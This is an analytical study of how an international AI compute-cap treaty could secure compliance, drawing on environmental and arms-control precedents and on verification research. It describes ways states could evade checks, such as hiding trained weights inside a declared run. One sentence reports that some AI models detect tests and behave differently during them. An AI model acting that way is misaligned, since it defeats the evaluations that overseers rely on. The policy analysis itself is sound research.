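The Kyoto Protocol's 1.3 penalty did not keep Canada in the treaty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, so it left just before the commitment period ended. Its environment minister said that complying would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars and complained that the treaty did not bind the United States or China, so Canada might well have left even without the penalty.

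The penalty was also weak because each country had to agree to its own next allowance and could bargain for a larger one or refuse to accept any. Its legal force was in doubt too, because the protocol required a formal amendment for binding consequences, but the parties adopted the penalty by an ordinary decision.

The same formula would do little in an AI treaty. If State A exceeded the training cap by 3.7 × 10^24 operations, it would have to limit its next run to about 9.5 × 10^25, only 5% less than it could otherwise use. State A would also keep the model it trained in breach of the cap.

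### Paris: a committee that cannot punish

The 2015 Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of 12 experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". A party can refer only itself to the committee. The committee must act on its own initiative if a party fails to submit a required document, such as its climate plan or progress report. It cannot judge whether the plan is ambitious enough or whether the party has carried it out. It can talk to the party's government, help it find funding, recommend an action plan or state publicly that a document is missing.

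The committee has therefore dealt mainly with missing documents. Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their new climate plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025. A committee of 12 people can hardly work through so many late plans one by one, and being late carries little stigma when most parties are late.

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio calls for an AI agreement modelled on Paris, with commitments that governments regularly strengthen. She would add testing, limits and verification from nuclear treaties, and political bodies that can impose consequences on parties that ignore their commitments. Those additions would remove the mildness that made the Paris procedure easy to accept. However, a mild procedure does not guarantee that states will stay, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January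 2026.

### Aarhus: complaints from the public

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in Europe and Central Asia rights to get environmental information, have a say in decisions and have their case heard in court. Any person or organisation can complain to the convention's compliance committee that a country has violated those rights, and the committee can keep the complainant's identity secret. The committee's nine members serve as individuals, and environmental groups can nominate candidates.

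Citizens have sent the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee about 200 complaints, many times more than governments have. Governments are reluctant to accuse one another because doing so could damage diplomatic relations, but a resident who was refused a document doesn't have that concern.

The parties still decide whether to endorse the committee's findings. In 2017 the committee concluded that the European Union gave environmental groups too little access to its courts. The EU objected, and the parties postponed their decision for four years. By then the EU had changed its law, so the finding may have prompted the change even without the parties' endorsement.

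Belarus, by contrast, left the convention in 2022. The parties had suspended its special rights and privileges the year before, after it shut down an environmental group that had used the complaints procedure.

| Procedure | Who can start a case | Who decides | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Any party, the secretariat or the party itself | All the parties, on the advice of ten of them | Suspension of privileges, including trade |
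| Kyoto (enforcement) | Any party, expert reviewers or the party itself | Ten individuals | Deduction at 1.3 times the excess; no permit sales |
| Paris | The party itself, or the committee if a document is missing | 12 individuals | Public statement that a document is missing |
| Aarhus | Any party, the secretariat or a member of the public | All the parties, on the advice of nine individuals | Suspension of special rights and privileges |

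The chapter *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* also places CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, among the older procedures. CITES is unusual because it regularly uses trade suspensions. It can recommend that all its parties stop trading in listed wildlife with a country that lacks adequate laws or fails to report.

### What the model needs

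A facilitative committee works best when a country fails mainly because it lacks money, staff or control over its industry. Under an AI treaty, a country could easily fall short on chip inventories for these reasons, but they are much less likely to explain a breach of the training cap. A government or company that can pay for 30,000 advanced chips can also afford to count how many operations it runs. One exception is a state whose companies break the cap without its knowledge, much as Chinese foam makers broke the ban on CFC-11.

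The help must also be worth having. A treaty fund could pay for inspectors, software and training, which would attract a country with a small government and a few data centres but mean almost nothing to the United States or China. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive, but export controls might forbid it, just as sanctions have blocked aid to North Korea.

Reliable data is harder to get for AI than for ozone. Anyone with the right instruments can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air, but a training run emits no comparable gas. A satellite might detect a large data centre's waste heat, but not whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

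Trade records are a partial substitute. Under the Montreal Protocol, exporters named the destination for 99% of the exports they reported for 2024, and the secretariat passes this information to the importing countries. An AI secretariat could similarly compare chip makers' sales with each country's inventory. This comparison would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made secretly for itself.

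A facilitative committee also needs time. Russia took five years after its warning to stop producing ozone-depleting substances, which was tolerable because the ozone layer thins and recovers over decades. A prohibited training run can finish in 100 days, and training less the following year does not undo it. The committee can therefore safely give a country extra time to file late paperwork only if that country has too few chips to do much harm in the meantime.

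### The late declaration before a committee

This procedure suits the case of State C's missing inventory well. State C reports itself, so no other government has to accuse it. The committee asks what State C already knows about its chips and what help it needs.

They agree on a plan. State C might declare its three largest data centres within three months and the rest within nine, while the treaty's fund pays for two or three specialists. The other parties approve the plan and treat State C as a party in good standing as long as it meets each date. They also caution State C that they may restrict its chip imports if it misses one. Under the Montreal timetable, State C might wait almost a year for the annual meeting to approve the plan, so an AI treaty should let the committee approve simple plans itself.

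Before granting extra time, the committee should check how many chips manufacturers have sold to State C. At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed in the measurement dispute, a country would need about 7,900 chips to reach the cap within a year:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 31,536,000) ≈ 7,900 chips.

If the records show 2,000 chips, the committee can wait for State C to compile the inventory. If they show 20,000, State C could finish a prohibited training run in under five months, so inspectors should visit its main data centres while it compiles the inventory.

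The offer of help also lets other parties test State C's excuse. A government that really lacks staff should welcome specialists it doesn't have to pay. If State C turns them down and keeps asking for more time, other parties have good reason to suspect that it is hiding something.

### The hidden hall before a committee

The procedure is too slow for the concealed data centre. The secretariat would send State B's complaint to State A within two weeks, but the case might take six months to reach the committee. In that time the data centre's 5,000 chips could perform 3.2 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the cap. If the annual meeting is another year away, the run could be nearly complete before the parties vote.

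State A can deny that the hall exists. The committee cannot visit without an invitation, and it has no useful help to offer because State A already has enough money and expertise. State A also paid for the hall and wants to keep it, whereas the Chinese government gained little from the illegal foam factories. If a company had built the hall without State A's knowledge, a quiet warning might work as well as it did with CFC-11.

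An Aarhus-style right of complaint could help expose the hall. An engineer or a neighbour could report it confidentially, and State B would not have to reveal what its satellites can see. But a complaint that named the site would warn State A as soon as the committee forwarded it. The treaty would have to let the committee pass such a report to the inspectors before telling State A anything.

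## Help or punishment as the way to secure compliance

Facilitative committees are based on the idea that a government in breach of a treaty usually wants to comply and needs help. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether this is true. According to the managerial theory, most breaches come from confusion about the rules or a lack of capacity, so advice, money and clearer rules work better than sanctions. According to the enforcement theory, states comply only when breaking a treaty would leave them worse off.

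### The managerial theory

In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) adopt the working assumption that states tend to keep their treaties. They give reasons for finding this plausible but admit that nobody can prove it, because there is no sensible way to count how often states comply. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it is unclear whether to count each neighbour it didn't invade, such as Turkey or Jordan, as a case of compliance.

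One reason is that governments have too little time to reconsider every commitment. Officials follow the existing rule by default, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. Governments also join only the treaties they choose, after long negotiations that adapt the text to their interests. Finally, officials feel bound by law and resent others who break it. If the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence without the ABM Treaty, the United States would have responded with some weapon of its own. The same act in breach of the treaty would have soured relations across the board. (An enforcement theorist could fairly call that reaction a punishment.)

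Chayes and Chayes give three reasons why states that mean to comply with a treaty might still breach it. The first is ambiguity. GATT banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers limit their American sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a breach. Under Ronald Reagan, the Pentagon checked its missile-defence tests against its own classified reading of the ABM Treaty, which Soviet lawyers had not seen. The counting dispute is also a problem of ambiguity.

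Governments may also fail to comply because they lack the capacity. Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to change how power stations and drivers behave. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, mostly because the others lacked the expertise. Rich countries can also lack the capacity to enforce their own rules. Iraq bought supplies for its secret nuclear programme from American and West German companies despite both countries' export controls.

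The remaining cause of non-compliance is delay. Treaties often require changes that take years, so a country may appear to be in breach while it is moving steadily towards compliance.

Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, not perfect compliance. For example, American drivers commonly exceed the motorway speed limit by about ten miles an hour, and the police mostly let them. Security treaties need stricter compliance because more is at stake, but even there governments tolerate some breaches. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of many violations but never seriously tried to leave the ABM Treaty, even over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

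To address the causes of non-compliance, parties should clarify the rules, provide money and expertise, and make each other's behaviour visible so that governments have to explain it. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) quotes the Chayeses' later view that the power to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and probably ineffective.

The claim that states seldom break treaties on purpose is the weak point in Chayes and Chayes's argument. They rely mainly on general familiarity with foreign affairs, supported by Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American diplomacy, which found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment became inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. The low number may mean that the United States is law-abiding or that it seldom makes inconvenient commitments.

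### The enforcement reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, attribute high compliance to states avoiding treaties they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn. We can therefore learn little from a high rate of compliance unless we know how difficult the treaty was to comply with.

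They measure difficulty by the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe what that would have been, so they suggest estimating it from the state's position at signing or from the trend in earlier years.

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% to show why depth matters. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5%. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer. Even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions,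 but the relationship between depth and punishment is quite general.

In this model, a penalty works if the cheater loses at least as much from it as they gained by cheating, regardless of the harm to the victim. The WTO requires retaliation to match the victim's loss, so a breach could still be profitable if the cheater gained more than the victim lost.

The arms control record partly supports Downs and colleagues. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels. SALT II would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40%. Neither agreement required much restraint, so neither needed much enforcement. But the INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles and START I cut warheads by about 40%, also without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing,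 so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is convincing for START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the INF Treaty of 1987.

They also found breaches that the managerial causes cannot explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% heavier than announced. A lack of capacity does not explain why a government would build an oversized cruiser. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of.

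Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all of them complied. Managerial theorists credit the change from limiting discharges to requiring equipment, which inspectors can easily see. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance seems to have required both that inspectors could spot a breach and that owners would lose money if one was found.

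Downs and colleagues think changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more to bring about cooperation than either enforcement or dispute settlement. They also explain why penalties stay low. In trade, each government expects that it will sometimes want to protect a powerful industry, so it prefers a penalty it could bear itself.

### Do treaties change states or select them?

The orchestra comparison points to a statistical difficulty called the selection problem. If only willing states join a treaty, its members will behave better than other states even if the treaty has no effect.

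States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that acceptance made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and other countries in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in the years just before signing. The Fund normally encouraged a government to remove its restrictions and only then urged it to sign. von Stein built a statistical model to allow for motives that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to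 liberal economics, and concluded that the legal promise itself constrained states very little.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) put her revised estimate at 13 points. They reply that a treaty can select willing states and also hold them to their promise when circumstances later change. A government might remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign. They also argue that her method is unreliable and that most of the gap between 27 and 13 comes from other choices, such as how each model handles the time since a country's last restriction.

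They then switched methods and tried to match 66 countries that signed with similar countries that had not, based on past restrictions, income, openness to foreign capital and other factors. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of them. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points. It includes both 13 and 27, so the result doesn't show which is closer to the true effect. Matching also cannot rule out that a motive nobody measured explains the difference.

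The evidence for selection is strong, and the treaty probably had some effect as well. This evidence does not show whether help or punishment works better, because the Fund did not directly reward signing or punish a refusal to sign. Any effect on signatories probably came from concern for their reputation with investors.

A later, much broader project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, according to its leader's article for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. This is tentative support for the enforcement theory, because governments choose which treaties have enforcement mechanisms and the selection problem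 therefore arises here too. The team also found that successful treaties seemed to work through norms and socialisation, which is closer to the managerial view.

### Using both

Tallberg concludes from the European Union (EU) and a comparison with other treaties that help and punishment each work better when the other is available. The EU combines them in what he calls a "management-enforcement ladder". It first gives poorer regions money to adapt, allows new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If a government still falls short, the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates with it and can take it to the European Court of Justice, with financial sanctions as the last step.

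The EU is an unusually favourable case, however, because an independent Commission brings the charges and an independent court decides them. Member states can also sue one another, but they hardly ever do, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. An AI treaty would probably depend on governments accusing each other. Siegel (2006), in *Law and Order in the European Union*, found that even within the EU, neither theory sufficiently explains why some members comply better than others.

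### What it takes to deter a cheat

Suppose that breaking a treaty is worth 10 to a state, that it has a 30% chance of being caught, and that it loses *L* if caught. It keeps the 10 either way. Its expected profit from cheating is

10 − 0.3 × *L*

so the penalty deters it only if *L* is above 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. The penalty has to be more than three times the gain. If other governments impose the penalty only half the time, the figure doubles to 67. If inspectors double the chance of detection to 60%, it falls to 17. Better inspection can therefore replace a good deal of punishment.

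Unconditional help does not change this calculation. If every party receives a grant worth 5, the state gains 5 whether it cheats or complies, so cheating is as attractive as before. The grant affects the state's choice only if the state would lose it when caught. The grant is then part of the penalty, and the other losses need to total only about 28.

If a state cannot comply, help works and punishment does not. Suppose State C needs specialists costing 4 to compile its chip inventory and does not have the money. A grant of 4 would let it compile the inventory, but threatening it with a loss of 33, or even 333, would not. Threats also fail when a state has honestly misread the rules, because it does not know that it is risking a penalty.

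The calculation so far assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even if caught. If inspectors could catch it early enough to take the gain away, it would keep the gain only 70% of the time. Its expected profit would then be 7 − 0.3 × *L*, and a loss of about 23 would be enough to deter cheating. The necessary penalty therefore rises from about 23 to about 33 when the gain becomes irreversible before detection.

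The gain from a violation may also weaken the penalty. If a prohibited AI model helped its owner withstand half the effect of sanctions, the threatened loss would have to be 67. If the model were worth 100 instead of 10, the threatened loss would have to be at least 333, which may be more than anyone could impose on a nuclear power. If so, the other parties would have to stop the training run before it finished.

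### A training cap and a duty to report

A training cap of 10^26 operations can be shallow for one party and deep for another. A country with 2,000 chips could not reach the cap within a year, so it gives up nothing. A country whose companies would otherwise train a model with 10^27 operations has to cut that run by 90%. An unchanged cap also becomes deeper as chips improve.

Compliance figures for such a treaty could be misleading. Suppose 153 states join and only three have enough chips to break the cap. If all three cheated, the compliance rate would still be 98%.

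The managerial theory would probably describe most parties to the cap well, while the enforcement theory would describe the few that could exceed it. Either theory could explain the counting dispute, since State A may sincerely believe that generating synthetic data is not training but also benefits from that belief. Clarifying the rule is the right first step in either case. If State A does not change its behaviour after that, ambiguity no longer explains it.

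Failure to report is usually a managerial problem. Chayes and Chayes describe states' reporting under treaties as generally disappointing, which they attribute to weak bureaucracies and the low priority states give to reporting. Other parties tend to treat a missing report as a technical lapse unless the treaty depends on the data. An AI treaty would depend on such data, so the parties should quickly help State C submit its late declaration.

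State A also failed to report when it hid the data centre, but it knows where its chips are and chose not to declare them. Advice on filling in the form would not change that choice, so a reporting duty needs penalties for false declarations as well as help for states that declare late.

### The case that a rival would cheat

Some sceptics think that neither help nor punishment would secure compliance between the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American think tank, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a limit that slowed only the United States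 would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

The same penalty may deter one country but not another if their breaches are not equally likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach is worth 10 to either country, but that American courts, journalists and whistleblowers give an American breach an 80% chance of exposure, against 30% for a Chinese one. The penalty would have to exceed 12.5 to deter the United States and about 33 to deter China, so a penalty of 20 would deter only the United States.

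Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification close to impossible, because a single model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, and inspectors would see no change in the equipment. They maintain that computing time, trained models, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing these arguments, and that they edited it.

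Their example concerns how people use a finished model, which a cap on training would not restrict. Training needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They assume the cheater is a well-resourced government, and think physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

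Another proposal is to limit how fast data can pass between small groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors could check equipment, as they do with the ballast tanks on oil tankers, instead of reconstructing what the operator did with it. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could help expose what inspectors miss.

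Scher and Thiergart write that most of their methods need years of research. They also warn that a developer could spread a training run across many sites, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. One method, re-running part of a declared computation to check it, requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

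Verification research therefore addresses only part of the objection. Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking compliance is probably feasible if governments have the political will and let inspectors in. But Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join only if it sees an advantage, and inspection technology cannot disprove that.

They would instead have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This also depends on knowing where chips go, and they concede that current controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Still, leaks would do less damage to an export control than to a treaty, because a smuggled chip narrows the American lead, while a secret training run could put the party that obeyed the treaty behind. Scher and Thiergart themselves accept that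 an agreement may be unnecessary in the short term if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and protects its models from theft.

The Soviet record supports the sceptics less than they suggest. Chayes and Chayes agree that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a deliberate breach, but they regard most of the other alleged violations as debatable, and none of these threatened the basic bargain that neither side would build a nationwide missile defence. Tolerating similar violations would be harder to justify for AI if a single training run above the cap could change the balance between the two countries.

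### Facts that would decide between the theories

The choice between help and punishment depends most on how much a state gains from extra compute. If a model trained with twice the permitted compute were only slightly better than a legal one, states would have little reason to cheat, and help and publicity might be enough. If it were far more capable, enforcing the compute cap would require strong penalties or a reliable way to stop a training run.

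Timing matters almost as much, because inspectors who visit once a year could easily arrive after a run like the 100-day one in the measurement dispute had ended. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so even if inspectors watched an operator delete one copy, they could hardly prove that no others existed. The gain from a completed run should therefore count as irreversible.

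Governments' beliefs about the danger affect how much the cap demands of them beyond what they would do anyway, just as they affect the value of a court clause. A government that fears losing control of a model above the cap would hold back even without a treaty, so managerial methods could work even between rivals. A government that expects the same model to give it a military lead would need a stronger reason to comply.

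The parties could also use the mistakes in one another's reports to judge whether those mistakes are honest. Honest errors in estimating compute should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should become rarer as a country gets help. If a country's errors are nearly always underestimates and occur mostly in runs close to the cap, they are unlikely to result from confusion.

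## Expert bodies for technical disagreements

Some treaties send technical questions to specialists instead of judges or diplomats. Lawyers call this expert determination, and the parties agree beforehand whether the finding will bind them.

An arbitral tribunal decides which state is right in law, whereas an expert might find only that utilisation was 36%. Fact-finding is broader, since investigators may also need to establish who carried out an act, as they did after chemical attacks in Syria. Scientific advisers answer general questions, such as whether larger training runs produce more dangerous models, and don't judge any one state's conduct.

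### The Indus treaty's engineer and its court

The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty gives Pakistan most of the water in three rivers that flow into it from India. India may build hydroelectric plants on them, but the treaty limits their design so that India cannot hold back or suddenly release too much water. Commissioners from the two countries first discuss any question. If they disagree, the question can go to a neutral expert, who is an experienced engineer, if it is on a list of technical subjects, or to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers.

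The expert route worked fairly well the first time. Pakistan challenged India's Baglihar dam, and a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, decided the case in 2007. The process took about a year and a half, according to the World Bank, which appoints the expert if the two governments cannot agree on one. Lafitte required India to reduce the dam's storage and raise its water intakes, but accepted the gated spillway that Pakistan opposed.

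The next case went badly because each government chose a different procedure. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to examine two other Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. In October India asked for a neutral expert to examine almost the same questions. The World Bank paused both appointments that December and didn't let the two cases proceed until 2022.

India argues that the court should not exist. *The Indus waters treaty* (2026), an article posted by the Embassy of India, Thimphu, argues that such a court requires either both governments' agreement or the failure of negotiation or mediation. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in 2023. In January 2025 the neutral expert, Michel Lino, found that he too was competent to act.

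The court has since ruled that its interpretation of the treaty binds later experts, in an award summarised in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). An expert's decision binds the two countries and any court, but only on the particular plant and question that the expert examined. India also has the burden of proving that its designs comply.

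In April 2025, after a militant attack in Kashmir, India declared the treaty "in abeyance". It then withdrew from the expert proceedings it had started. Lino refused to suspend them because that would have let one party decide when a case stops and resumes.

Lino could not stop construction, however. Pakistan had asked him to seek a promise that India would delay concreting part of the Ratle dam. He replied that the treaty gave him no such power, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026). He warned India only that it might have to alter finished work. On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that the treaty remains in force and barred India from concreting the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, expected in July 2027, according to Arab News. *Hague arbitration panel says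 India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that India rejected the ruling.

An AI treaty could avoid the double proceedings by having one body receive every complaint and divide the issues between experts and judges. It should also let the experts order a party to preserve evidence, because State A can delete its training logs much faster than India can build a dam.

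### Special arbitration, the high seas panel and the test ban

Annex VIII of the law of the sea convention makes specialists the arbitrators in disputes over fisheries, the marine environment, marine research, and navigation, including pollution from ships. Each side appoints two of the tribunal's five members, preferably from lists of experts kept by international organisations such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The two sides agree on the president, or the UN Secretary-General chooses if they can't. The tribunal's decision is binding. Two states can also ask such a tribunal only to establish facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise.

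Annex VIII would suit a measurement dispute, but there is no public record of any state using it. It applies only when both states have chosen it for the subject in question, and few states have. Other cases normally go to ordinary arbitration under Annex VII.

The 2023 high seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, has a weaker procedure. Harvard University's *Settlement of Disputes* notes that parties may refer a technical dispute to an ad hoc expert panel. They must set up the panel together, so either can block it, and the panel tries to resolve the dispute without a binding procedure. The treaty also has a permanent Scientific and Technical Body. Under the text published by the Centre for International Law (2023), its members serve as experts rather than delegates, but they only advise the conference of the parties.

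Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network that monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. A data centre sends member states the raw and analysed readings. The treaty is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but the network is already operating.

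Shared data can correct a mistaken suspicion. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after instruments recorded a tremor near the Novaya Zemlya test site. Seismologists in several countries placed the source under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres away, and that November the CIA accepted that the tremor had not been a nuclear explosion.

| Procedure | Who makes the finding | Can one state start it alone? | Effect |
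|---|---|---|---|
| Indus neutral expert | One engineer | Yes, on listed subjects | Binding for the plant examined |
| Annex VIII tribunal | Five specialists | Yes, if both states have chosen Annex VIII | Binding |
| High seas expert panel | Specialists whom the parties appoint | No | Not binding |
| Test-ban data centre | Each government, using shared data | The data arrive automatically | None in itself |

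A similar centre for an AI treaty could collect sensor readings from declared sites, but sending the raw readings to every party would be far more controversial than sharing seismic data. Readings from an earthquake station reveal little about a country's industry, whereas detailed readings from an AI data centre could help a competitor.

### What each kind of AI evidence can show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how governments might check large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for months. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six largely independent "layers" of checks:

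1. Security features built into chips
2. Devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

The personnel-based checks could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade most of the technical checks until researchers make much more progress.

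| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most a site could compute in a given time | What the chips did |
| Power readings | When the chips were active | The exact number of operations |
| Network readings | Whether chips exchanged data as they would in a large training run | That the declared work was the only work |
| Rerun of declared work | That a sample of the work gives the declared result | That nothing else ran |
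| Model evaluation | Some of what a finished model can do | How much compute went into it |

Power readings give only a rough indication of how much computation a chip has done. A chip's utilisation can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, and its power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, how often it fetches data from memory, its temperature and its age. When a chip runs faster, its power use rises more steeply than its output. The same reading may therefore correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or answering users' questions.

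In a rerun, a verifier takes a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeats a short stretch of training on the same data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. An exact match is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Large groups of chips do not always add in the same order. Engineers can force them to, and Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable systems, but forcing a fixed order can slow other hardware down.

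A verifier that tolerates small mismatches leaves some room for cheating. A government could also train a model secretly and hide its weights in the data for a small declared run, which would then appear to have produced the model. Baker and colleagues suggest making this harder by checking that the training code has the normal structure.

Evaluations, which test a finished model's abilities, are poor evidence of training compute because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Inspectors also need to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart propose running tests inside secure hardware that lets neither side see the other's secrets, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Some models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them.

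### Telling 30% from 40%

In the measurement dispute, the two states disagree only about utilisation, which State B puts at 40% and State A at 30%, so recounting the chips would not help. A power meter might narrow the range, but a chip waiting for data still uses electricity.

Training records would be much more useful. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A standard model needs about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and so 3 × 10^12 operations per token. At full speed, the 30,000 chips perform 3 × 10^19 operations a second. They would therefore process

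at 40%: 1.2 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 10^12) = 4 million tokens a second

at 30%: 0.9 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 10^12) = 3 million tokens a second

Over 100 days, this comes to about 35 trillion or 26 trillion tokens. An expert with access to the logs could check which total is right, rerun a few randomly chosen stretches, and calculate the operations directly.

State A might have left a quarter of the training out of its logs. The expert can test for this by comparing the declared work with the chips' total running time, which was 72 million chip-hours. If State A performed only the 7.8 × 10^25 operations it declared, chips running at 40% utilization would have needed only 54 million chip-hours. Training during the other 18 million chip-hours would be enough to take the run over the cap.

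But an honest State A with inefficient software would show the same gap. Baker and colleagues warn of such false alarms. They recommend assuming a utilisation rate that operators can achieve in practice and helping slow operators reach it. They also suggest checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

### What an error margin permits

Because the cap corresponds to 38.6% utilisation, an estimate of 40% establishes a breach only if its margin of error is under 1.4 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would clear State A even with a margin of 8.5 points. For this run, State A's claim would therefore be much easier to prove than State B's.

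Such precision is hard to achieve. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that the speed of its chips varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. An expert who took measurements only during the cool hours of the night could be off by much of the permitted error.

Suppose the expert estimates 40% with a standard error of one point and normally distributed errors. If there was no earlier reason to favour one figure over another, the chance that the run broke the cap is about 92%. That is enough for a tribunal that asks only whether a breach is more likely than not, but it fails a 95% standard. Engineers can calculate this probability, but the treaty has to set the standard of proof and should also state who bears the burden. If State A had to prove compliance, as India must under the Indus treaty, it would lose on these figures under either standard.

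European Union rules allow a much larger error. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate this figure from their hardware or from the size of the model and its data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement.

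If State A reported 7.8 × 10^25 operations with that margin, the true figure could be as high as 1.01 × 10^26, just over the treaty's cap. The EU can tolerate such an error because exceeding its threshold is legal. A developer that does so must notify the Commission and manage the model's risks, and it may argue that the model is not especially dangerous. A treaty that prohibited runs above its cap would need better measurements, or a cap low enough that a small overshoot would do little harm.

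### Responding to an ambiguous result

For evidence that does not settle whether a state complied, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses:

1. **Clarification.** The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a consultative commission.
2. **Focused investigation.** It examines the suspicious site or activity more thoroughly, for example by rerunning more of the declared work.
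3. **More intrusive checks.** Automated tests reveal more detail, or more people get access to the records and eventually to the code.
4. **A precautionary pause.** In extreme cases, the verifier demands that some or all of the state's AI data centres shut down during the investigation.
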